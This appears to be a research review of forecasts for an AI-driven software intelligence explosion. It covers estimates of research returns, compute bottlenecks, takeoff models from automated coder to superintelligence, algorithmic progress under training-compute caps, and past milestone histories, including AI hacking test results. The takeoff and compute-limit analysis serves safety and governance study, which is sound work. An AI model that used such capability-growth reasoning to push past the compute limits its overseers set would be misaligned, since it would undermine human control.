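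That figure and several others come from Epoch AI, which interprets them more cautiously. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* has its best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure how much each change improves its play and keep a record of the tests they run. Its estimate of r for Stockfish is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For the other four fields, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement, so each estimate is based on a single data point. The median estimates for these fields were all above 1, but none of the results rules out a value below 1.

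Some of these numbers also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The image-recognition estimate is for training efficiency, but a company that wants more AI researchers needs models that run more efficiently. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI analysis of image recognition in which the two improved at nearly the same rate, with training efficiency doubling every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. It is unclear whether this also holds for language models that do research.

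Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is between 1 and 4. This range is higher than most of the historical figures because they adjust for two things. Improvements made after training, such as tools that let a model act on its own, combine with better training algorithms and might double r. Counting new capabilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. It is reasonable to raise r for both reasons, but the size of each adjustment is largely guesswork.

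They then cut the range for r to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more computing power every year during the historical progress. In the formula for b, an r of 2 means ten doublings take 3.3 times as long as the first, while an r of 0.5 means they take 1,023 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, all ten take between a little over three months and 85 years. They say they hesitate to give a probability for a software intelligence explosion, but put it at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows development.

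### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so a company with a million automated researchers could still be short of chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

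*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, Epoch AI) estimates that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute and one third on researchers. In a competitive market, these shares would indicate how much each input contributes, so 1% more compute would give about 0.67% more research, and 1% more labour about 0.33% more. With compute held fixed, doubling the number of researchers would then speed up research by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26.

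This divides the relevant value of r by three. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from published papers, 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for image recognition, fall to 0.63 and 0.42. With the figure for language models, each doubling takes 44% more research than the last (2^(1/1.89) is 1.44), but the researchers work only 26% faster, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

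Counting papers is a crude way to measure research, so Ho and Whitfill also use OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT. The company's compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, which gives a weighted average of 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r was slightly under 1 even before the correction for fixed chips.

These numbers could be wrong in either direction. Language models benefit from ideas developed elsewhere, such as residual connections, a design feature inspired by work on image recognition. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise r. But the model has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With enough researchers, it would predict enormous progress within minutes, before anyone could finish an experiment.

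Using weights of two thirds and one third also assumes that labour can always replace some compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tries to measure how far this is true. In its baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour can hardly replace compute, and extra AI researchers would soon have almost nothing useful to do without more chips. Cunningham and his co-authors, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

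The disagreement depends on how large an experiment has to be for researchers to learn something useful from it. Eth and Davidson point out that better software lets researchers run experiments with less compute. If a company could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher could run GPT-3-sized experiments. But they acknowledge that researchers may not learn much from such experiments about a system many generations later.

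If software becomes 100 times as efficient, a company can run 100 times as many experiments of the old size on the same chips. But if a useful experiment always needs 1% of the chips used for the largest training run, the company can run no more useful experiments than before. The actual increase is probably somewhere between these two cases. Results from small models predict some abilities of large ones, but not reliably, so companies will probably still need some large experiments.

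Abundant AI labour would also change which research is worth doing. A company could concentrate on prompting, fine-tuning and software tools, which need fewer chips, but historical data can't show how much progress would be left in those areas. Ho and Whitfill would rather test the question directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Such experiments would provide much better evidence than another estimate from growth rates, although only a few companies could afford to test ideas at the largest scale.

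### Efficiency and capability

Using a single r assumes that enough weak researchers can equal one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI can already perform, and *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all.

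Self-sustaining acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own r, and whether progress accelerates depends on the lower value.

Tadepalli's value for efficiency is 1.07, which is the growth in software efficiency (0.92 a year) divided by the growth in research staff (0.86). His value for capability is 3.45, based on METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in its suite. Under his assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. When he varies the inputs over plausible ranges, both values are above 1 in 49% of simulations.

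He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, and it may well be too high, because the model assumes that chips for experiments are not a bottleneck. The capability figure also depends on METR's 96 tasks being representative of AI research, which is doubtful because horizons seem to differ greatly between kinds of AI development work. The average rate of automation could be high while a few important tasks hardly improve.

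| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chess engine | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Epoch AI, image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| The same, on fixed chips | 0.63 | 0.36 to 1.07 |
| Eth and Davidson, growing hardware | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson, fixed hardware | none given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency only | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

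None of these estimates settles whether r is above 1. The most useful new measurement would be the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli finds that published sources disagree on this rate by a factor of ten. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. But it wouldn't answer the question about experiments, which his model leaves out.

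### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model includes experiment compute as a limit from the beginning. In the model, a company with plenty of automated programmers soon runs short of chips for the experiments they implement. After that, further speedups come mainly from better research taste, which the model therefore tracks separately from coding skill.

It divides development into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding and becomes an automated coder. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher, making it a superhuman AI researcher. The length of this second stage depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated, how quickly its taste improves, and how much a shortage of experiment compute limits the benefit of automated coding. In the third, AI does all the research and improves until it approaches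 the limits of intelligence. In some simulations, it becomes superintelligent within months of automating research. In others, progress slows and the company needs more chips to reach superintelligence.

The superhuman AI researcher in this model is a weaker milestone than the one in AI 2027. It only has to match the productivity of the project's best researchers, and does not also have to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. It must match them using 1% of the company's compute, while the automated coder may use 5%.

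The AI Futures Project asks whether progress would accelerate if only research taste improved after full automation. The answer depends on how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last. This corresponds to an r of about 0.79, close to the chess estimate, though the two methods have little in common.

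That result is very uncertain. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17% of all simulations, they speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each doubling took roughly 0.7 times as long as the last. Progress in the full model is faster than it would be from taste alone, because the company keeps adding chips and automated coding still helps a little. With Lifland's inputs, there is a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and a 43% chance that it follows within three years.

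Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60% in his own forecast. The model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips, and the possibility that companies move towards research that needs fewer experiments. The larger increase for three years makes sense, since improvements in chip production take time to have an effect.

In this model, the remaining progress also tends to be faster when coding is automated early. Among the simulations that automate coding in 2027, 35% have doublings that accelerate more sharply than in AI 2027, compared with 17% of all simulations. One reason is that the forecasters assumed fast progress in coding goes with fast progress in taste. Kokotajlo isn't sure that the overall pattern is right, because companies that take longer to automate coding will have many more chips when they do.

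### What changed after AI 2027

Most of the corrections to AI 2027 made AI's help with research weaker or later. With median inputs, they moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates, mainly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
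| Counting experiment compute as an input | 1 year |

The two-year delay comes partly from correcting a conceptual mistake. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the rate of software improvement drifts back down unless AI's help keeps increasing. In the older model, the forecasters had unknowingly assumed that if AI made research twice as productive, software would improve at twice the rate indefinitely. They also found a bug that overstated AI's help in the years before the superhuman coder, and they chose a more pessimistic way to estimate that help.

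The forecast for the period after the superhuman coder also had a weakness, because Kokotajlo and Lifland derived r from their guess about how many years of human research separate the superhuman coder from the superhuman researcher. Their estimates of r were 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, which put b between 0.64 and 0.78. The newer model uses data on how quickly AIs have passed through the range of human ability on various tasks. This is a better basis, though most of those tasks presumably have little to do with choosing experiments.

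Training time also causes delay. A new algorithm doesn't make AI smarter until the company trains a model with it, and the December forecasting model left this out. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has simulated the leading AI's training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely and slows the forecast somewhat.

Eth and Davidson had considered the same problem. If the first training run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. But a company that uses better algorithms to shorten its training runs gains less capability from them. A related model by Davidson suggests that retraining would make the time from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. Retraining would probably delay an intelligence explosion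 without preventing it.

The August update also contains a change in the opposite direction. After seeing early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste, Lifland raised by about a tenth his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. He also now thinks a top researcher's taste is worth four times the median researcher's, up from 3.7. Separately, to allow for delays that a simple model might miss, Halstead has a quarter of his simulations take at least six months to go from automated coder to AI that matches top experts in nearly every field.

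### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of how much AI research is now done by AI. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by how much time its staff spend on each, and rated how automated each one was. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

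The share of tasks that AI automates doesn't translate directly into speed. Davidson's formula gives a speed-up of between 1.35 and 2.5 if AI fully takes over 26% of the tasks. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which is within this range. The formula doesn't count the time people spend supervising Claude or the help Claude gives with work it doesn't lead. Anthropic has published only totals, so outsiders can't check whether the remaining 74% includes the tasks that slow down everything else.

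Faster progress is also weaker evidence of an explosion than it may seem. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the company was adding chips and staff throughout. Software alone could sustain an explosion only if progress kept accelerating without these additions.

Cunningham and colleagues try to separate the two. They multiply how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI's capabilities, and how much better AI adds to research effort. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without additional people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that, for progress to accelerate this way, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point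 has added around 9% since the launch of coding agents, so the feedback is "not currently strong enough".

The index rises by about 15 points a year, so the difference between 9% and 15% a point compounds. A year's rise makes research 3.6 times as productive at 9% a point and eight times as productive at 15%. The 9% may be too high, because programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, and all of that speedup came from a single year's rise in the index, the return was under 4% a point.

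Naam also finds little sign of an explosion in OpenAI's internal data, though the data covers too short a period to rule out one that begins later. Cunningham and colleagues find that the return has been increasing recently, and their result doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They call their calculation tentative. One input they need is how much compute companies use to run AI for research, which no company has published.

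They also describe how progress could accelerate for a while and then stall. AI is likely to improve some algorithms much more than others, with the largest gains where a computer can quickly check whether a change helped. Amdahl's law applies here too, so the acceleration ends once the other algorithms account for most of the training costs, unless AI also learns to improve those.

AI might also rapidly become better at improving algorithms without becoming better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *narrow* acceleration, and they think it could extend to mathematics and coding, where answers are relatively easy to check. Broader abilities could lag if they depend on data that better algorithms can't replace. AI might then quickly reach a threshold defined by finding flaws in software, but could still be years from one that requires good judgment in many fields.

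## How much remains for a project with limited compute?

A project that cannot enlarge its training runs can still approach the threshold, because better algorithms and data raise effective compute without adding operations. Effective compute grows through software, cheaper chips and higher spending, and a legal limit on training FLOP leaves only software. A fixed budget is less restrictive, because the same money buys more operations every year. Software alone multiplies effective compute by a factor *a* each year. If *a* is 3, a project with capped training compute closes a 100-fold gap in effective compute in 4.2 years. A project with a fixed budget takes 3.5 years if FLOP per dollar also grows at the 23% a year Davidson expects at first. The result depends mostly on *a*, and published estimates of it range from about 3 to 60.

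### How fast do algorithms improve?

By the best-known estimate, the training compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predict text. They found that the compute needed halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from later training.

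Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measure capability more broadly by placing many benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

C = k × log F + b,

where b is the quality of the software. They estimate k from families of models that differ mainly in size, and attribute the remaining progress to b. Their main result is about sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on the model family. It is sensitive to k because the yearly saving in compute is an exponential of the rise in b divided by k. If the true k is half as large, sixfold progress becomes 36-fold. The main estimate of k comes from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

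*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses a simpler method to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks, he finds the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median across levels is a 16-fold drop per year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusts most is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

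The results for individual capability levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which took a huge amount of compute to train. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth as much, but algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Outliers like this distort the average, so the median is a better summary. A commenter thought that Grok 3 and one Llama model accounted for the results, but removing both left the median at 16 and lowered the average only to 44. MIRI's summary of the work gives Scher's overall guess as 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

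In another of his comparisons, a small model from the Qwen family outperformed a much larger one from 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. That is a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But the small model writes much longer answers and takes more compute to run, so a project short of chips would lose part of the saving when it used the model.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | 100-fold gap, training compute fixed | The same gap, training compute quadruples yearly | Time added by the cap |
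|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 6x | 2.6 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 16x | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 7 months |
| 60x | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 3 months |

Dividing Epoch AI's twelvefold growth in effective compute by threefold progress in software leaves roughly fourfold growth in compute. A cap on training compute adds years if algorithms improve slowly but only a few months if they improve very fast.

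Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Closing the 100-fold gap would take two years at the best guess, and between 1.2 and 6.6 years across the interval. The guess includes training after the initial run, for which there is hardly any public data.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

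The figures of 16 and 60 measure *catch-up progress*, the rate at which the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. A project aiming for a threshold nobody has reached needs *frontier progress*, meaning algorithms that get more out of the largest training runs. Frontier progress is harder to measure because we would need to know how well older algorithms would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them.

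Catch-up is probably faster, largely because of *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute. Estimates of catch-up treat this as a more than thirtyfold reduction in compute because they exclude the compute used to train the larger model. But someone has to train the larger model first. If no run has exceeded 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach the capabilities of a 10^25 model, but it can't by itself produce those of a 10^26 model.

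Followers also know that a capability is possible, and sometimes how the leader achieved it. On the other side, Scher mentions that if extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, a better algorithm there could match the effect of an enormous amount of compute. Even so, the catch-up rates are a poor guide to the progress of a leading project, or of a world where every project is under the same cap. The first two rows of the table suit those cases better, though the threefold figure is probably too low for current methods because it omits later training.

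### Gains that need scale

Even threefold progress may be too high an estimate for a project with fixed compute, because some of the measured progress came from scaling up. Epoch AI illustrates this with a comparison of an LSTM and a modern transformer from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. For the same result, the transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute at 10^15 FLOP and a 26th at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The advantage grew fourfold although both designs stayed the same, and a project that remained at 10^15 FLOP would have gained nothing from that growth.

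If the trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage at that scale exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the design change and a better balance between model size and training data. The paper describes long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare design changes, so a project with capped compute could go years with progress well below average and then make a large gain at once.

Suppose half of the threefold yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from scaling up. A project with fixed compute would then improve by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, a year, and closing the 100-fold gap would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2. The true share is unknown, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, which is very far from 10^23. Epoch AI points out that models improved a lot in the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. Better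 data would also help a project with fixed compute, unless the data is useful only at larger scale.

### Less compute for experiments

A rule that limits only the size of training runs still lets a project use its other chips for experiments. A chip shortage or a small budget limits both training runs and experiments, so the algorithms also improve more slowly.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out an extreme case in which progress in algorithms depends only on compute for experiments. If A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E the compute for experiments, they assume that

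dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much it helps to run more experiments. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. In this model, a project that halves the growth of all its research compute also halves the growth of its time horizon.

If E stops growing, algorithms still improve, but more slowly every year. For a project that starts with threefold yearly progress, solving the equation gives

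T = (100^β − 1) / (β × ln 3)

for the 100-fold gap. That is about 8 years if β is 0.25, 16 years if it is 0.5 and 90 years if it is 1. These values of β are only examples, but they show how misleading it could be to assume a constant *a* when experiments are also short of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar, nearly constant rate on a logarithmic scale, flattening somewhat at the top. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it provides no evidence for the more controversial assumption that researchers, whether human or AI, can't compensate for a lack of experiments.

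If compute follows OpenAI's own projections, growing at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards, the model forecasts that AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the work falls in the slow period. The forecast starts from a seven-month doubling time for time horizons, but more recent estimates are about four months, so the dates are probably too late. Milestones reached before compute growth slows aren't delayed at all.

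Automated research could make the delay much shorter. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that, under one assumption about how well labour can replace compute, unlimited AI labour on fixed chips could raise the pace of software progress to about 30 times today's. At that pace, closing a 100-fold gap would take about seven weeks instead of 4.2 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume no growth in training compute in their forecast of about a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence. Both results are uncertain, but they suggest that a cap adds more time if it takes effect while people still do most of the research.

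### What is left for a follower

A follower may have less work left at a milestone than the leader had there. Both must increase effective compute by the same factor to get from the milestone to the threshold, but the leader had to discover how. By the time the follower reaches the milestone, some of the leader's methods may already be public, and the follower may be able to train on the leader's outputs. It then needs fewer years of human research, and its effective compute can grow at the catch-up rate. With fixed training compute, closing a 100-fold gap takes 1.7 years at 16-fold progress a year, compared with 4.2 years for a leader at threefold progress a year.

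How much a follower can copy depends on how far behind it is. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project cited an analysis that put Chinese AI about seven months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, so this estimate is also a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag. If the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to about a fourfold gap in effective compute.

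If the leader takes two years to get from the milestone to the threshold, a follower seven months behind reaches the milestone when the leader is less than a third of the way there, so it can copy only the leader's early work. If the leader takes six months, it has already crossed the threshold by then, and the follower could copy everything, although the leader might not release the models it built along the way. Benchmark scores may also make followers look closer than they are, because developers of later models have had more time to train for the tests.

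If catch-up progress is 16-fold a year, the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls fivefold in seven months. A project limited to a fifth of the leader's training compute would therefore be about seven months behind, and one limited to a hundredth would be roughly 20 months behind. These estimates depend on the leader continuing to advance and on others being able to learn from its work. In an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the leader would slow the follower too. If he is right, forecasters shouldn't expect a follower to keep its catch-up rate after the leader stops.

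### Forecasting under a limit

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents this scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. AI Futures Project added the simulated training run to its takeoff model while working on this plan. A company with fewer chips has to train a smaller model or wait longer for the run to finish, so including the run lets the forecasters estimate how much a cut in compute would slow progress.

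The forecasters' model links effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which allows a rough estimate. If software accounts for threefold of the twelvefold growth in effective compute, it contributes 44% of the index's 15-point annual rise. Freezing training compute would then reduce the rise to 6.6 points a year, even if research continued at the same speed. The estimate is only a rough guide because, as the forecasters say, treating training compute as a single number that determines capability is "increasingly fraught".

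Limited compute accounts for only part of the ten-year delay in Plan A. The governments in the scenario also try to slow algorithmic progress, so that most improvement comes from larger training runs. That would make the remaining time easier to forecast, because developers know in advance how much compute a training run will use but can't know which algorithms will be discovered.

Scher's colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team have drafted an international agreement that would limit training FLOP. Anyone who sets such a limit must choose the number without knowing where dangerous capability begins. Davidson would not be surprised by a gap of one order of magnitude or of eight. If regulators froze training compute at the milestone, software progress of threefold a year would cross the smaller gap in 2.1 years and the larger one in 17. For any given gap, threefold annual progress takes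 less than four times as long as 60-fold, so uncertainty about the size of the gap affects the forecast more than uncertainty about the speed of algorithmic progress.

Regulators can allow for this uncertainty by setting the limit lower. Each tenfold reduction adds 2.1 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and 10 months if they improve 16-fold. It might add more, because some algorithmic improvements help less at small scale. But a lower limit also rules out a larger number of useful systems that pose no danger.

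A fixed compute limit becomes less restrictive every year. In September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later, developers could match its benchmark score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, one-twentieth as much. His critic predicted about 3 × 10^23. On either estimate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out that level of capability in 2025 but allowed it in 2026. If the compute needed fell 20-fold every year, regulators would have to lower the limit just as fast to keep that capability out of reach.

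## What has happened after earlier milestones?

Nobody can yet check forecasts for the period between automated coding and superintelligence, because no project has fully automated coding. But AI has advanced from an intermediate level to a higher one many times in mathematics, hacking, driving and board games. Each advance took anywhere from two months to more than 40 years.

### Mathematics

In July 2025, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 original mathematics problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist several days. The best models at the time solved about 5% of them. The best score rose to 48% over the next ten months, and four months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. Soon afterwards, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had also solved the last problem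 on which every AI had failed.

The final sprint is partly an illusion, because Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it fixed 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7. Two systems have scores on both versions:

| System | Original set | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 58.5% |
| Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% |

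The co-mathematician's first score comes from an anonymous wiki page (AgentWiki's *FrontierMath*) and its second from a newsletter (abvx's *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*), both weak sources. But GPT-5.4 Pro's score changed by a similar amount between Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and a later listing in Mikhail Doroshenko's benchmark newsletter. If these figures are right, repairing the test accounted for about 28 of the 50 points gained between May and September, and better systems for the other 22.

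The faulty problems had capped the score. If no model could get credit for any of the 19, the cap was 62%, and a system at 48% was already more than three quarters of the way there. The chart that people saw in May therefore made AI look only halfway up the scale, when it was much closer to the highest score it could get.

Even after this correction, progress was very fast. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% as recently as early 2026, while its successor Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the limit on how much text a model could process on each problem also rose tenfold in November 2025, because models kept exceeding the old limit. Since a computer can easily check the answers, developers can also train models on large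 numbers of similar problems. OpenAI's success does not appear to come from having seen the problems in advance. It paid for the benchmark and has access to more than half of the problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI had never seen and only 25% of the ones it had.

An AI can get a perfect score on this test and still solve very few open mathematics problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026 and gave five AIs a budget of $300 for each problem. Astra, which had the perfect score, solved two of the problems (3%), and the other AIs solved none.

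Research problems with known, fairly short solutions fall in between. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on such problems, gave several systems ten new ones in October. Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a more expensive system built on Astra, solved nine. Each solved two more than in the previous round. AI in autumn 2026 had reached the end point, was most of the way there or had barely started, depending on which of the three tests a forecaster uses to define the end point.

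Results also depend on how a test is run. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserves its earlier reasoning between requests. The second score would put the end of that stretch in September 2026, while the first would mean that it hadn't ended.

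### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, got through 16 steps on average. The first complete attacks came in April, about two months later.

A rough calculation shows why halfway can be so close to the end. Suppose that each step succeeds with the same probability p and that the first failure ends the attempt. The average number of completed steps is then

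p + p² + … + p³²,

which comes to 16 if p is a little over 95%. At 98%, half of all attempts go through to the end. The model has to fail less than half as often at each step, but it doesn't need to learn anything new. This is too simple, because at 95% about a fifth of Opus 4.6's attempts should already have succeeded. Some steps were presumably much harder than others, and a model that could get past them had most of the remaining attack within reach.

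OpenAI's own cybersecurity ratings rose quickly too. The company first treated a model as High in February 2026, and seven months later, in September, it announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra met the next level, Critical. The true interval is uncertain because the first rating was a precaution, and OpenAI hadn't shown that the February model was at the High level. If models reached that level only later, the interval was shorter. Astra also existed inside the company before the announcement, which shortens the interval too.

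OpenAI's test results suggest that much of the progress toward the threshold came in one generation. On an established test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built another test from flaws found in the previous three months. On that test, Astra scored 39% and Sol scored 5.5%. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they are a good reason not to judge how far a model is from a threshold by a test on which models already score near the maximum.

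### Driving, biology and research

In 1995, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States, with people working the pedals. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in 2020, 25 years after that demonstration, and at first the service operated only in the Phoenix area.

Andrej Karpathy, who led the team behind Tesla's driving software, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that each further "nine" of reliability takes about the same amount of work. Going from 90% to 99% is one nine, and going from 99% to 99.9% is another. If a nine takes W years of work, then reducing the failure rate from f₀ to f₁ takes

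W × log₁₀(f₀ / f₁).

He recalls that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, roughly one every two years. At that rate, a system that fails once in ten trips would need ten years to reach one failure in a million. This is one engineer's impression, and a company with much better methods could go faster. But it explains how driving could look nearly solved for decades, since the last nines hardly change the percentage of trips that succeed.

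The same arithmetic applies to the network attack. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, half of the attempts succeed. For 99 out of 100 attempts to succeed, the failure rate per step has to fall from 2% to about 0.03%, which is more than 60 times lower. How much effort remains therefore depends on how reliable the AI has to be before it is dangerous. An attacker who can try again needs only one success, while a company that wants to do without its programmers needs nearly all of their work done properly. The history of self-driving cars therefore doesn't show that dangerous hacking must be far away.

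Anthropic's models have reached CB-1, the company's level for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but in June 2026 it judged that they had not reached CB-2, which concerns new kinds. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards in 2025 because of this kind of risk. If we count from then, its models had gone about a year without reaching CB-2. One likely reason is that biological work needs slow laboratory experiments, so developers can't train a model on millions of automatically checked attempts as they can in hacking. The step from CB-1 to CB-2 may also be bigger than the one from High to Critical, because two companies chose the levels separately and nobody has put them on a common scale.

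OpenAI provides the ongoing case closest to the period that forecasters care about. In September 2026 the company said it had an automated "research intern", an AI that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, 18 months later. Because this is a target, it is better evidence of OpenAI's plans than of the remaining effort. The intern is also a weaker starting point than an automated coder. A delay would still be informative, because the intern should already be helping with the work.

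### Chess and Go

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast depends on how long AI takes to get from the level of an average researcher to that of the best one. In chess, AI took 30 years to cross a comparable range. In 1967, the program Mac Hack played in human tournaments and reached a rating of around 1,500, typical of an ordinary club player. In 1983, Belle became the first program to earn a master title, with a rating of about 2,250. In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800. Progress did not speed up near the end, averaging roughly 45 points a year from 1967 to 1983 and 40 points a year from 1983 to 1997.

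Go programs of the late 1960s could beat only beginners, and the best ones didn't reach the level of strong amateurs until about 2012. DeepMind's AlphaGo then beat a professional in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Progress from beating beginners to playing like a strong amateur took more than 40 years, while progress from there to beating Lee took about four.

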